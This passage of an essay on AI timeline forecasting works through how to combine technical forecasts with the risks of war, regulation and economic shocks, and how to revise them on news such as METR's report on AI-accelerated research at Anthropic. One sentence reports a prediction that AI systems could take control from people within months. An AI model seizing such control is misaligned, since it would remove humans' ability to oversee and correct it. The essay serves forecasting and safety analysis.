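A one-year stop barely changes the forecast at any of these probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 30% belongs in the last column, because they counted only regulation that delays AGI past the deadline. That 30% lowers the forecast to 42%, but only for someone who expects governments to hold AI back that long.

A chance of 5% to 10% seems reasonable for a worldwide stop that begins before transformative AI exists and lasts about ten years. This is below the 17% suggested by past restraint because AI is more valuable than most of the technologies in that comparison. It is also in the lower half of the 5% to 20% range for Plan A, which would let AI reach the level of human experts before halting it. At those odds, deliberate restraint lowers a 60% forecast by one or two percentage points. The reduction would be larger for someone who expects transformative AI to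 arrive late in the twenty-year period, since governments would have more time to agree and a ten-year stop would be more likely to last beyond the end of the period.

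## Combining the parts into one probability

A forecaster who has estimated the speed of AI progress and the chances of a war and a ban still has to combine these estimates into one probability. One method is to list every condition that must hold for transformative AI to arrive within twenty years and multiply the probabilities. Another is to treat transformative AI and political shocks as competing events, and estimate how often a shock comes first and how long it delays AI. Starting from the same estimates, the two methods can give answers 17 percentage points apart.

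### The ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten conditional probabilities.

| Step towards transformative AGI by 2043 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn new skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
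| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The result is low mainly because the probabilities of the five technical and industrial steps multiply to only about 1.1%, compared with about 38% for the five steps on avoiding derailment.

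The figures for regulation and war come from the previous two sections. For pandemics, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from a 1% yearly chance of an outbreak as deadly as the 1918 influenza, or about 18% over twenty years. They expected better countermeasures and thought most outbreaks would not delay AGI past 2043, so they put the chance of such a delay at 5%. They added another 5% for delays from engineered pandemics. For depressions, they counted one in about 200 years of American history that clearly slowed technology, which implies a 10% chance over twenty years. They assumed that half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043.

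Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to try other numbers, but it is hard to get a high probability. Raising the lowest figure, the 16% for running costs, to 100% gives only 2.5%. Doubling all five technical figures, capping each at 100%, and removing the risks of regulation and AI-caused delay gives about 14%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that most of the contest judges' range of 10% to 45% was too high, while their critics concluded that the method was flawed.

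### Why long chains tend to give low answers

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a political forecast to show what can go wrong. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. Once Trump had passed four of the six stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

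Yudkowsky blames three common mistakes for probabilities that come out too low. People don't adjust their estimate for each stage enough when they assume that the earlier stages have succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities to very high ones, so anyone can lower the answer by listing more stages. If each of ten estimates is nine-tenths of its correct value, their product is about a third of what it should be.

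The first mistake can have a very large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI progress over the next twenty years is equally likely to be fast or slow. Five technical steps each have an 80% chance of success if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. Before anything has happened, each step looks 45% likely, and five such figures multiply to less than 2%. But the real chance that all five succeed is

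0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.16

Success at the first step is strong evidence that progress is fast, so the second step should get a probability of 72% and the later ones about 80%. A forecaster who leaves them all at 45% gets a combined probability nine times too low.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of this problem and discussed Silver's forecast. They say they adjusted their figures, for example by assuming that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than today's world does. They also say their steps are general enough to cover many routes, since the only specific technology the steps require is computer chips made in expensive factories and powered by electricity.

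As a check, they applied the same method to 2100 and got 41%. This shows that a long chain of steps can produce a high probability when the deadline is distant. It doesn't show that they adjusted the 2043 figures enough for the links between steps, because over eighty years most of the steps are likely to succeed however the forecaster treats those links.

Their estimate for chips and power seems to have this problem. They considered seven levels of need, measured in silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips. They put the chance of meeting the need at 98% for 100,000 wafers, 34% for ten million and less than 1% for a billion. Weighting all seven levels equally gave an average of 46%. But this step in the chain assumes that AI already costs less than $25 an hour to run, which is most likely if it needs relatively little computing power, so the lower levels should count for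 more. Leaving out the two highest levels would raise the average to about 64%.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, someone who had worked on the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. But a long chain is a poor way to estimate steps that depend on the same underlying progress, so a single estimate for the five technical steps together would be safer.

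### Taiwan, regulation and other routes

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum also questioned how the derailment steps fit with the technical ones. If the world has greatly expanded chip production, as the fifth step requires, much of the new capacity will probably be outside Taiwan, so a war there would do less damage. The two authors called this a great criticism and said they might have relied too much on today's distribution of chip production.

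Correcting the chance that war does not derail AGI from 70% to 85% raises their final answer only from 0.40% to 0.49%. The correction matters more to someone with a high technical estimate. If the five technical steps together had a 60% chance, it would raise the answer from 23% to 27%.

Regulation has a similar problem, because strict rules would slow research on algorithms and chips too. If the technical steps have all succeeded on time, strict regulation probably never happened. Suppose that it has a 30% chance overall, and that the technical steps have a 20% chance of success with it and 60% without it. Among the cases where they succeed, the share with strict regulation is

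(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 0.13

A forecaster who multiplied by 70% at this point would be counting some of the same delay twice.

The authors replied that their first five steps give the chance of transformative AGI if nothing derails it, and the other five give the chance that nothing derails a world otherwise on course for it. This avoids the double counting as long as the technical estimates leave out regulation and war. The calculation is then a forecast without disruption multiplied by an adjustment for disruption, which is a reasonable structure.

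Omitting other routes to AGI is a harder problem for the 0.4% estimate. One critic pointed out that the chain includes events that could set AI back but none that could help it recover. Governments might race to build AGI, a boom might pay for much more research, or an expensive early AGI might make the scientific discoveries needed for a cheap one. If each of these independently had a 5% chance of making up for a failure in the technical steps, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95³, raising the overall estimate from 0.4% to about 14%.

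The critic admitted that 5% might be too high. On Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures, the technology usually arrives decades after the deadline, and a boom can't easily make up that much time. But even 1% for each event would raise the estimate to about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that including such events gives much higher numbers, and called including them very reasonable. A figure as low as 0.4% depends on ruling out almost every surprise that could speed AI up.

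### Competing hazards

Now take the 60% undisrupted forecast from earlier sections, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 4.5% a year. Add a political shock with a 2% chance of starting in any given year, and assume that at most one occurs. The chance of twenty years without a shock is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The obvious way to combine the two figures is to multiply them:

0.60 × 0.67 ≈ **0.40**

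This answer is too low because it counts every shock as a failure, even a war that starts in the nineteenth year when AI had already arrived in the eighth.

If the shock halts progress for good, AI has to arrive before it does. As in the section on war, multiply AI's share of the two yearly rates by the chance that at least one of the two events happens within twenty years:

0.045/(0.045 + 0.02) × (1 − 0.67 × 0.40) ≈ **0.51**

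If the shock only halts progress for five years, and work then resumes at the old pace, there are three cases:

- With a chance of 67%, no shock occurs. Developers have the full twenty years, and AI has a 60% chance of arriving.
- With a chance of 26%, a shock starts in the first fifteen years. Developers lose five years, and the remaining fifteen give AI a 50% chance.
- With a chance of 7%, a shock starts in the last five years. Development continues until then, which gives AI about a 55% chance.

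Weighting each case by its likelihood gives

0.67 × 0.60 + 0.26 × 0.50 + 0.07 × 0.55 ≈ **0.57**

Simple multiplication therefore underestimates the probability by 17 percentage points. About 11 of those points come from cases where AI arrives before the shock, and the other 6 from cases where the shock comes first but development resumes in time.

The same approach works for any undisrupted forecast. Let *U*(*t*) be the chance that transformative AI arrives within *t* years of uninterrupted development, and let *D* be the number of years lost to shocks. The overall forecast is the average of *U*(20 − *D*) over the possible values of *D*. If the delays are short, a forecaster can subtract the average delay from the twenty years instead. A five-year halt with a 2% yearly chance removes about a year and a half on average, which leaves eighteen and a half years of development and a 57% chance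 of transformative AI.

The table varies the chance of a shock and the length of the halt. Its last column is 60% multiplied by the chance of no shock.

| Yearly chance of a shock | 2-year halt | 5-year halt | 10-year halt | Permanent halt | Simple multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 58% | 57% | 55% | 49% |
| 2% | 59% | 57% | 54% | 51% | 40% |
| 5% | 58% | 54% | 48% | 41% | 22% |

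Simple multiplication gives a lower probability than even a permanent halt would, and the error grows as shocks become more likely. With a 5% yearly chance of a two-year halt, it lowers the probability from 58% to 22%.

As with war, these results depend on when AI would otherwise arrive. If the whole 60% fell in the first five years, a five-year halt would leave the twenty-year forecast at 60%, because it would delay arrival to the tenth year at the latest. If the whole 60% fell in the last five years, the forecast would be about 42%, close to the result of simple multiplication.

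This partly defends Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who expected a late arrival. They also multiplied by the chance that war doesn't push AGI past the deadline, which is higher than the chance of no war. But a reader who expects AI around 2032 can't use their 38%.

### When AI progress itself causes the shock

So far we have assumed that shocks are equally likely however fast AI progresses. Under that assumption, fast progress lowers the chance that a shock will interrupt it, because transformative AI often arrives first. This effect is weaker if fast progress itself provokes shocks.

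A country might attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI, as described in the section on war. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares the attacker to a country that learns its rival will have nuclear weapons next year and can either surrender or gamble on destroying the programme.

AI progress also creates pressure for restraint. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. If AI progress stalled, few people would see a reason to negotiate a slowdown.

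Suppose the chance of a shock is normally 1% a year but rises to 10% a year during the three years before transformative AI would otherwise arrive. If each shock halts progress for five years, the 60% forecast falls to 56%, compared with 58% if the risk had stayed at 1%. If the halt is permanent, the forecast falls to 44%, compared with 55%. The link between progress and conflict matters most for lasting disruptions, because after a short halt, AI that was almost ready usually still has time to arrive within the twenty-year period.

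*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that China could attack Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI. A forecaster can split the risk of war into a roughly steady rate for wars with other causes and an extra rate that rises as AI comes closer to providing a decisive advantage. Nobody has good data for the extra rate, but guessing it separately is better than using a single average, because different news would lead the forecaster to revise each rate.

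Shocks can also affect each other. A war over Taiwan would probably cause a depression, and might lead governments to take control of AI companies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chances of five derailing events at 30%, 10%, 30%, 10% and 5%. If the events were independent, the chance of avoiding all five would be 38%. If the rarer ones happened only when the more common ones did, it would be 70%. If no two ever happened together, it would be 15%.

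Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conditional estimates allow for such links in principle. A forecaster who takes the chances of war and regulation from different sources can't rely on that. Delays can also overlap. Two five-year halts at the same time add five years in total, although a depression could also make rebuilding chip factories after a war much slower. An agreement between the United States and China might make war less likely by ending the race, in which case counting both risks in full would overstate the delay.

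### Reporting both forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) presents the model's forecasts and explains how its authors' own forecasts differ, although neither set adjusts for politics. Eli Lifland, for instance, moved the date by which he was 90% confident of an automated coder from 2062 to 2085. Readers can see the size of each author's adjustment and decide whether they accept the reasons.

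Forecasts also need clear labels, because readers may compare different statistics as if they were the same. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that several newspapers compared the group's earlier "most likely year" with a date that its new model had calculated from median inputs. Neither is the date by which the group gave AI a 50% chance of arriving. The group responded with a table that listed the statistics separately and distinguished the models' results from the authors' own views.

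The group's newer forecasts deliberately leave out political slowdowns. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says this is more informative than trying to account for them. Readers who need an all-things-considered forecast have to guess the adjustment themselves unless someone publishes one.

A short table can hold everything a reader needs. The example below uses the model question from the section on wording and the illustrative 60%. Its chances of war and a worldwide stop are close to the rough estimates in the previous two sections, and the one-year delay from an economic crisis is invented.

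| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Event and deadline | AI can do all the work of scientists and engineers in developing major new technologies, by 31 December 2046 |
| Date of the forecast | December 2026 |
| Undisrupted forecast | 60%, at a constant yearly rate |
| War or blockade that cuts off Taiwan's chips | 2.5% a year, with an average delay of three years |
| Worldwide stop to frontier training | 0.4% a year, lasting ten years |
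| Economic crisis, including one caused by a pandemic | 1.5% a year, with a delay of one year |
| All-things-considered forecast | 56% |
| Same forecast if AI progress raises the risk of war to 4% a year | 55% |

Together the three shocks set progress back by about two years on average, leaving eighteen years of development, which at the same rate give a probability of 56%. The list of shocks has to match what the undisrupted question excludes. Existing export restrictions don't need a row, because the 60% estimate is already based on their continuing. A state programme that speeds AI up doesn't need one either, because the undisrupted question allows it.

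The format also lets readers change the part of the forecast they disagree with and keep the rest. For example, a reader might think that a war over Taiwan would delay AI by ten years instead of three. Changing that row would leave the undisrupted forecast at 60% and lower the all-things-considered forecast to about 51%.

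## Revising the estimate when news arrives

The 56% forecast at the end of the previous section depends on separate estimates of technical progress, war, a worldwide stop and economic crises. News about any of them should change it, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if one view of the future is right, divided by its probability if another view is right. News that was equally likely under both views has a ratio of 1 and leaves the estimate unchanged, however dramatic it is.

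### A worked example: a crisis around Taiwan

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that China's government is content to wait and a 25% chance that it means to act. She puts the yearly chance that a war starts and stops Taiwan's chip exports at 1% if the government is content to wait and 8% if it means to act. The average risk is therefore 2.75% a year, within the range suggested in the section on war.

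China's coast guard then spends two weeks stopping cargo ships bound for Taiwan before it withdraws. She thinks a crisis like this had a 3% chance of happening this year if Beijing is content to wait and a 15% chance if it means to act. The likelihood ratio is 5, and her odds that Beijing means to act change from 1 to 3 against to 5 to 3 in favour:

1/3 × 5 = 5/3

That is a probability of about 63%. The table shows how this changes her other forecasts. It uses the 60% undisrupted forecast at a constant yearly rate and assumes at most one war, which halts AI progress for five years.

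| Event | Before the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| War within 5 years | 12% | 23% |
| War within 20 years | 34% | 58% |
| Transformative AI within 5 years | 19% | 18% |
| Transformative AI within 20 years | 57% | 54% |

The risk of war within five years almost doubles, but the AI forecasts hardly change, because the war may still never happen and would only delay transformative AI if it did. If the war started tomorrow, the five-year forecast would fall to zero and the twenty-year forecast to 50%.

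The 3% and the 15% are the weak points, since nobody has good data for either. Someone who thinks a government planning an attack would avoid alarming its neighbours might replace the 15% with 6%. The ratio would then be 2, and the chance that Beijing means to act would rise only to 40%.

A new export ban requires the same calculation plus one more step. The ban directly lowers the technical forecast by slowing the growth of compute in the countries it covers, and it is also evidence about whether stricter bans will follow.

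### Revisions a forecaster can see coming

A quiet year is evidence too. In the example, a year without a crisis has a 97% chance if Beijing is content to wait and 85% if it means to act, so the chance that it means to act falls from 25% to about 22.6%. Before the year begins, the forecaster thinks a crisis is 6% likely. Her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one, average out to the estimate she already has:

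0.06 × 62.5% + 0.94 × 22.6% ≈ 25%

To be consistent, a forecaster who expects next year's news to raise her estimate on average should raise it today. She can still think a small change in one direction is likely, as long as a less likely but larger change in the other direction balances it.

The rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, but not to a median date. At a constant rate of 4.5% a year, the median is always fifteen years away, so the median date moves one year later after each year without transformative AI. A forecaster could predict that shift in advance without making a mistake.

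### The AI Futures Project's revisions up to August 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes reasons for its revisions, so readers can follow how it responds to news. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI taking over its own research in 2027. At the time, the forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. The table gives two of the forecasters' subsequent medians for the automated coder, an AI that can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company.

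| Update | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The group lengthened its forecasts in December 2025, when it introduced a new model. It said this was largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less in the period before AI could do all the coding. It had also lowered its projections of compute and staff.

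In April, AI Futures Project moved the dates about a year and a half earlier, explaining that coding had progressed faster than expected over the previous three to five months. After METR revised its measurements and tested new models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need. The group gave some weight to the rapid growth in revenue from coding agents, and to AI company researchers who kept predicting that research would be automated even sooner than the group did.

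Two of these changes may partly count the same evidence twice. Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon helped shorten the estimated doubling time, and Kokotajlo's impression of the same model led him to lower the target. He could defend making both changes if the model was more useful than he would expect from its horizon, but the published explanation doesn't separate his impression from the measurement.

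In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared events with their scenario. They found in February that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described the August change as slight and expressed somewhat more confidence, because new methods based on coding speed-up and revenue gave dates similar to those from the time horizon method. Kokotajlo's median still moved by about seven months. Some of that may not be a response to news, because the August forecasts explicitly assumed development at the fastest technically feasible pace, and removing an allowance for delays makes a date earlier even if nothing has happened.

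### METR's report on Anthropic

The largest revision followed a report that METR published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

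METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. From October 2025 the score rose 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data is analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR suggested that the lower figure could arise because Anthropic's older models scored too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was as low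 as 1.3 or as high as 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Readers can't properly check that guess because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

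Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, argues that the finding is more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double:

1. Overall progress comes from both training compute and better software. If compute grows as before, software has to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Kwa's growth rates from the section on technical trends give 2.6. Effective compute would have to grow 169-fold a year instead of 13-fold, and with compute still growing 2.6-fold, software efficiency would have to grow 65-fold instead of fivefold.
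2. Software progress needs both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments stays on trend, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in software. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra puts this at 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By now it may be about 10 times.

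Cotra's result is close to the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic's employees had informally reported. She calls her estimate very uncertain, and the second step is the most disputed.

### The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029.

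They calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. One way to get this number is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. That put the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the fastest version of their own model had put the chance of an AI-driven acceleration this large by November at less than 4%.

They then filtered the model's runs, each of which uses different values for the uncertain inputs, and kept those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the median date later, because the remaining runs had slower growth.

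A simpler method, extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line, gave July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty in the inputs was handled. Another, extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, gave mid-2028.

Filtering follows Bayes' rule, but it treats the evidence as certain. A 4% chance means odds of 1 to 24. If METR was ten times as likely to publish its estimate in a world with this acceleration as in a world without it, the odds should rise to 10 to 24, or about 29%. Discarding every run without this acceleration raises the figure to 100%, although METR would accept a total acceleration as low as 1.3 and called the 80% a guess. Weighting each run by how well it fits METR's whole range would be a less extreme way to use the report.

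The failed prediction also casts doubt on the model. If the model left out something that speeds up research, the surviving runs may match November's figure only because their inputs are extreme, and those inputs could distort the resulting dates. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. The simpler methods provide some support, though most also depend on data from Anthropic.

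### Tadepalli's reply

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that he at first largely agreed with METR but changed his mind. His main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. He considers it extremely likely that Anthropic gave its researchers more experimental compute, because a company should do so when its researchers become more productive. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the trend growth of experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

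A factor of 1.24 is not enough to explain a doubling, since it leaves a factor of 1.6 (2 / 1.24) for AI assistance and everything else. It explains much more of METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which would leave a factor of only about 1.13.

Tadepalli also thinks that employees exaggerate how much AI helps them. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models, and he doubts that the researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

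Combined with the extra experiments, this gives roughly 1.24 × 1.11 ≈ 1.4, which matches METR's lower estimate. The sceptical explanation is therefore consistent, but the match may be a coincidence. The OpenAI question leaves out any help that GPT-5.2 already gave, and Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger than the survey implies. He points out that Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks, apparently without the best internal models, though it may still be behind on unreleased ones.

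His other objection matters more for transformative AI. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all office work would arrive before 2028. Getting there from a superhuman AI researcher may require data from other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence about how hard this is. Someone who already expected AI to master AI research and then stall has little reason to change that view.

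The size of a revision to a twenty-year forecast depends on how much more likely the news was if transformative AI arrives in that period than if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives transformative AI a 60% chance by 2046 starts with odds of 3 to 2. If she thinks METR's finding was three times as likely in a world where the AI arrives by then, her forecast rises to 82%. If she accepts most of Tadepalli's argument, she might use a ratio of 1.5, which gives 69%. Davidson similarly made a strong revision towards AI research being fully automated soon, but only a moderate one towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence.

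### Did people update too late?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the revisions but thought some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would still be surprised if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028.

Mowshowitz also reports that others revised their forecasts further. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now predicts very rapid progress and thinks AI systems could take control from people within six to twelve months. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. AI takeover, superintelligence and a superhuman AI researcher are different milestones, so their dates can't be compared directly.

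In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz's main complaint is that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that AI was speeding up their research. He notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. He made only minor changes to his own forecast, and argues that anyone who needed a major change had made a mistake earlier. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

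We can test this complaint with the rule about foreseeable revisions. Suppose that in October a forecaster would have moved her forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 to 60% if METR confirmed the acceleration, and to 15% if it didn't. If she thought confirmation was 75% likely, her forecast should already have been about 49%, and the report would have raised it by 11 points. A jump from 20% to 60% makes sense only if she had thought confirmation was about 11% likely. Given what the companies had already published, that was probably too low.

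But outsiders had reason to be cautious. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about the technology had come from the AI companies. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so an estimate from an unpaid outside group deserved more weight than the company's own.

Forecasters could have anticipated only part of the November news, because some of the information was private. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)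 concludes that models from mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Tadepalli makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people's revisions are "suspiciously asymmetric". In 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast towards earlier dates three times in a row. This could be a sign of asymmetry, but it is weak evidence on its own, because three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way.

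### Forecasts that respond to political news

The AI Futures Project gave no political reasons for its April, August and November revisions. Its newer forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns, so a law or treaty that delayed AI could not affect them. News about chip supply still could if it changed the group's compute projections.

Metaculus forecasts can respond to political news, and the crowd's date for general AI moved more than three years earlier during 2026. But the date combines many people's answers without a shared explanation, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to politics. To show readers the effect of an export rule or an election, a forecaster would have to publish one estimate before it and another after, with the technical inputs unchanged.

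Technical news can also change the political part of a forecast. On 12 September, while METR's staff were still at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. If evidence of rapid progress makes a slowdown more likely, a forecast that accounts for disruption should rise by less than one that assumes none.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Investors revise their expectations every day, and some of those revisions show up in bond prices. A government bond's yield is the yearly return an investor gets by holding it to the end of its term. In a simple economic model, the yield after inflation is roughly

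*r* = *ρ* + *p* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is how impatient people are, and *g* is how fast they expect their consumption to grow. *γ* measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to people as they get richer. *p* is the yearly chance of an outcome that would make the bond's payments worthless to its owner, such as human extinction or an economy with no scarcity. If investors start to expect transformative AI, *g* or *p* should rise, and so should yields. Greater uncertainty about future consumption can lower yields, because people save more as a precaution.

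Andrews and Farboodi tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), using 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. American government bond yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether the fall was due to chance, they repeated the analysis with other dates.

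They then sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus date for general AI had moved earlier or later. The fall in yields was statistically significant only for releases that had moved the date earlier. This finding did not depend on any one, two or three releases, though some results lost significance in other checks. Yields did not rise around the releases that had moved the date later, but those releases may still have been mildly good news, since expectations of AI's abilities were rising on other Metaculus questions.

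The fall is the opposite of what the simple model predicts if investors are starting to expect explosive growth. With *γ* set at 2, the average release would correspond to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly consumption growth, or 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. It seems strange that good news about AI should lower either.

Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations. AI might make the owners of risky assets richer while the households that buy safe bonds expect to consume less. It might send more money to rich people, who save much of it and bid up the price of bonds. Or it might improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer.

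*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues for the last explanation. If yearly productivity growth rose by a tenth of a percentage point, the fundamental value of American government debt would rise by $1.3 trillion, and yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully priced it in. Yields could therefore have fallen because investors expect AI to raise growth modestly, even if they don't expect a change as large as the industrial revolution.

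Another study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), compared models that anyone can download with models that companies keep to themselves. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones. That difference would be hard to explain only by how soon powerful AI will arrive.

The average fall is also puzzling because investors knew that new models would keep coming. If releases usually bring good news about AI, prices should already reflect it, and the surprises should roughly cancel out. Perhaps the models of these three years exceeded investors' expectations more often than they fell short, much as they did for many forecasters.

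The studies are good evidence that AI releases affect even assets with no direct connection to AI. But we can't derive from them a probability of transformative AI within twenty years, because the same fall in yields could mean faster growth, slower growth or safer government debt.

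## Telling a political shock from a change in the technical trend

In November 2026, AI forecasters got two important pieces of news within two weeks. METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and the American government tightened its limits on AI chips. A forecaster who revised her estimate only at the end of the month might not know how much of the change came from each.

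The distinction matters because a government can withdraw a rule that slowed progress, and progress may then recover. A slowdown that comes from researchers running out of good ideas will continue whatever governments do.

### Why the two are hard to separate

Technical trends already include the effects of past policy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The United States restricted chip sales to China throughout that time. A forecaster who extends the trend should therefore lower the projection only for rules newer than the data.

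AI progress also provokes political reactions, so restrictions and rapid progress may appear together in the data even if the restrictions slow progress down.

Sometimes a single cause produces both a political shock and a change in the technical trend. A financial crisis, for example, could reduce investment in data centres and also lead governments to protect their own industries with trade barriers. If AI progress then slowed, forecasters might blame the barriers for a slowdown that the crisis caused.

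Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving. Chipmakers then used it to plan their research and investment, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of early AGI can also attract money and talent, or alarm governments, which can make the forecasts wrong. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 persuaded companies to pause, the superhuman AI researcher it predicts would arrive later.

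A forecaster can allow for this influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that transformative AI would have a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years if nobody published a forecast. Each ten points in the published figure add one point to the real chance by attracting investment. The published figure *p* is then correct only if

*p* = 0.50 + 0.1*p*

which gives about 56%. If each ten points instead took away two by prompting regulation, the correct figure would be about 42%. Most forecasts have far less influence than this, but a famous one might not.

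### Why a conditional forecast does not measure an effect

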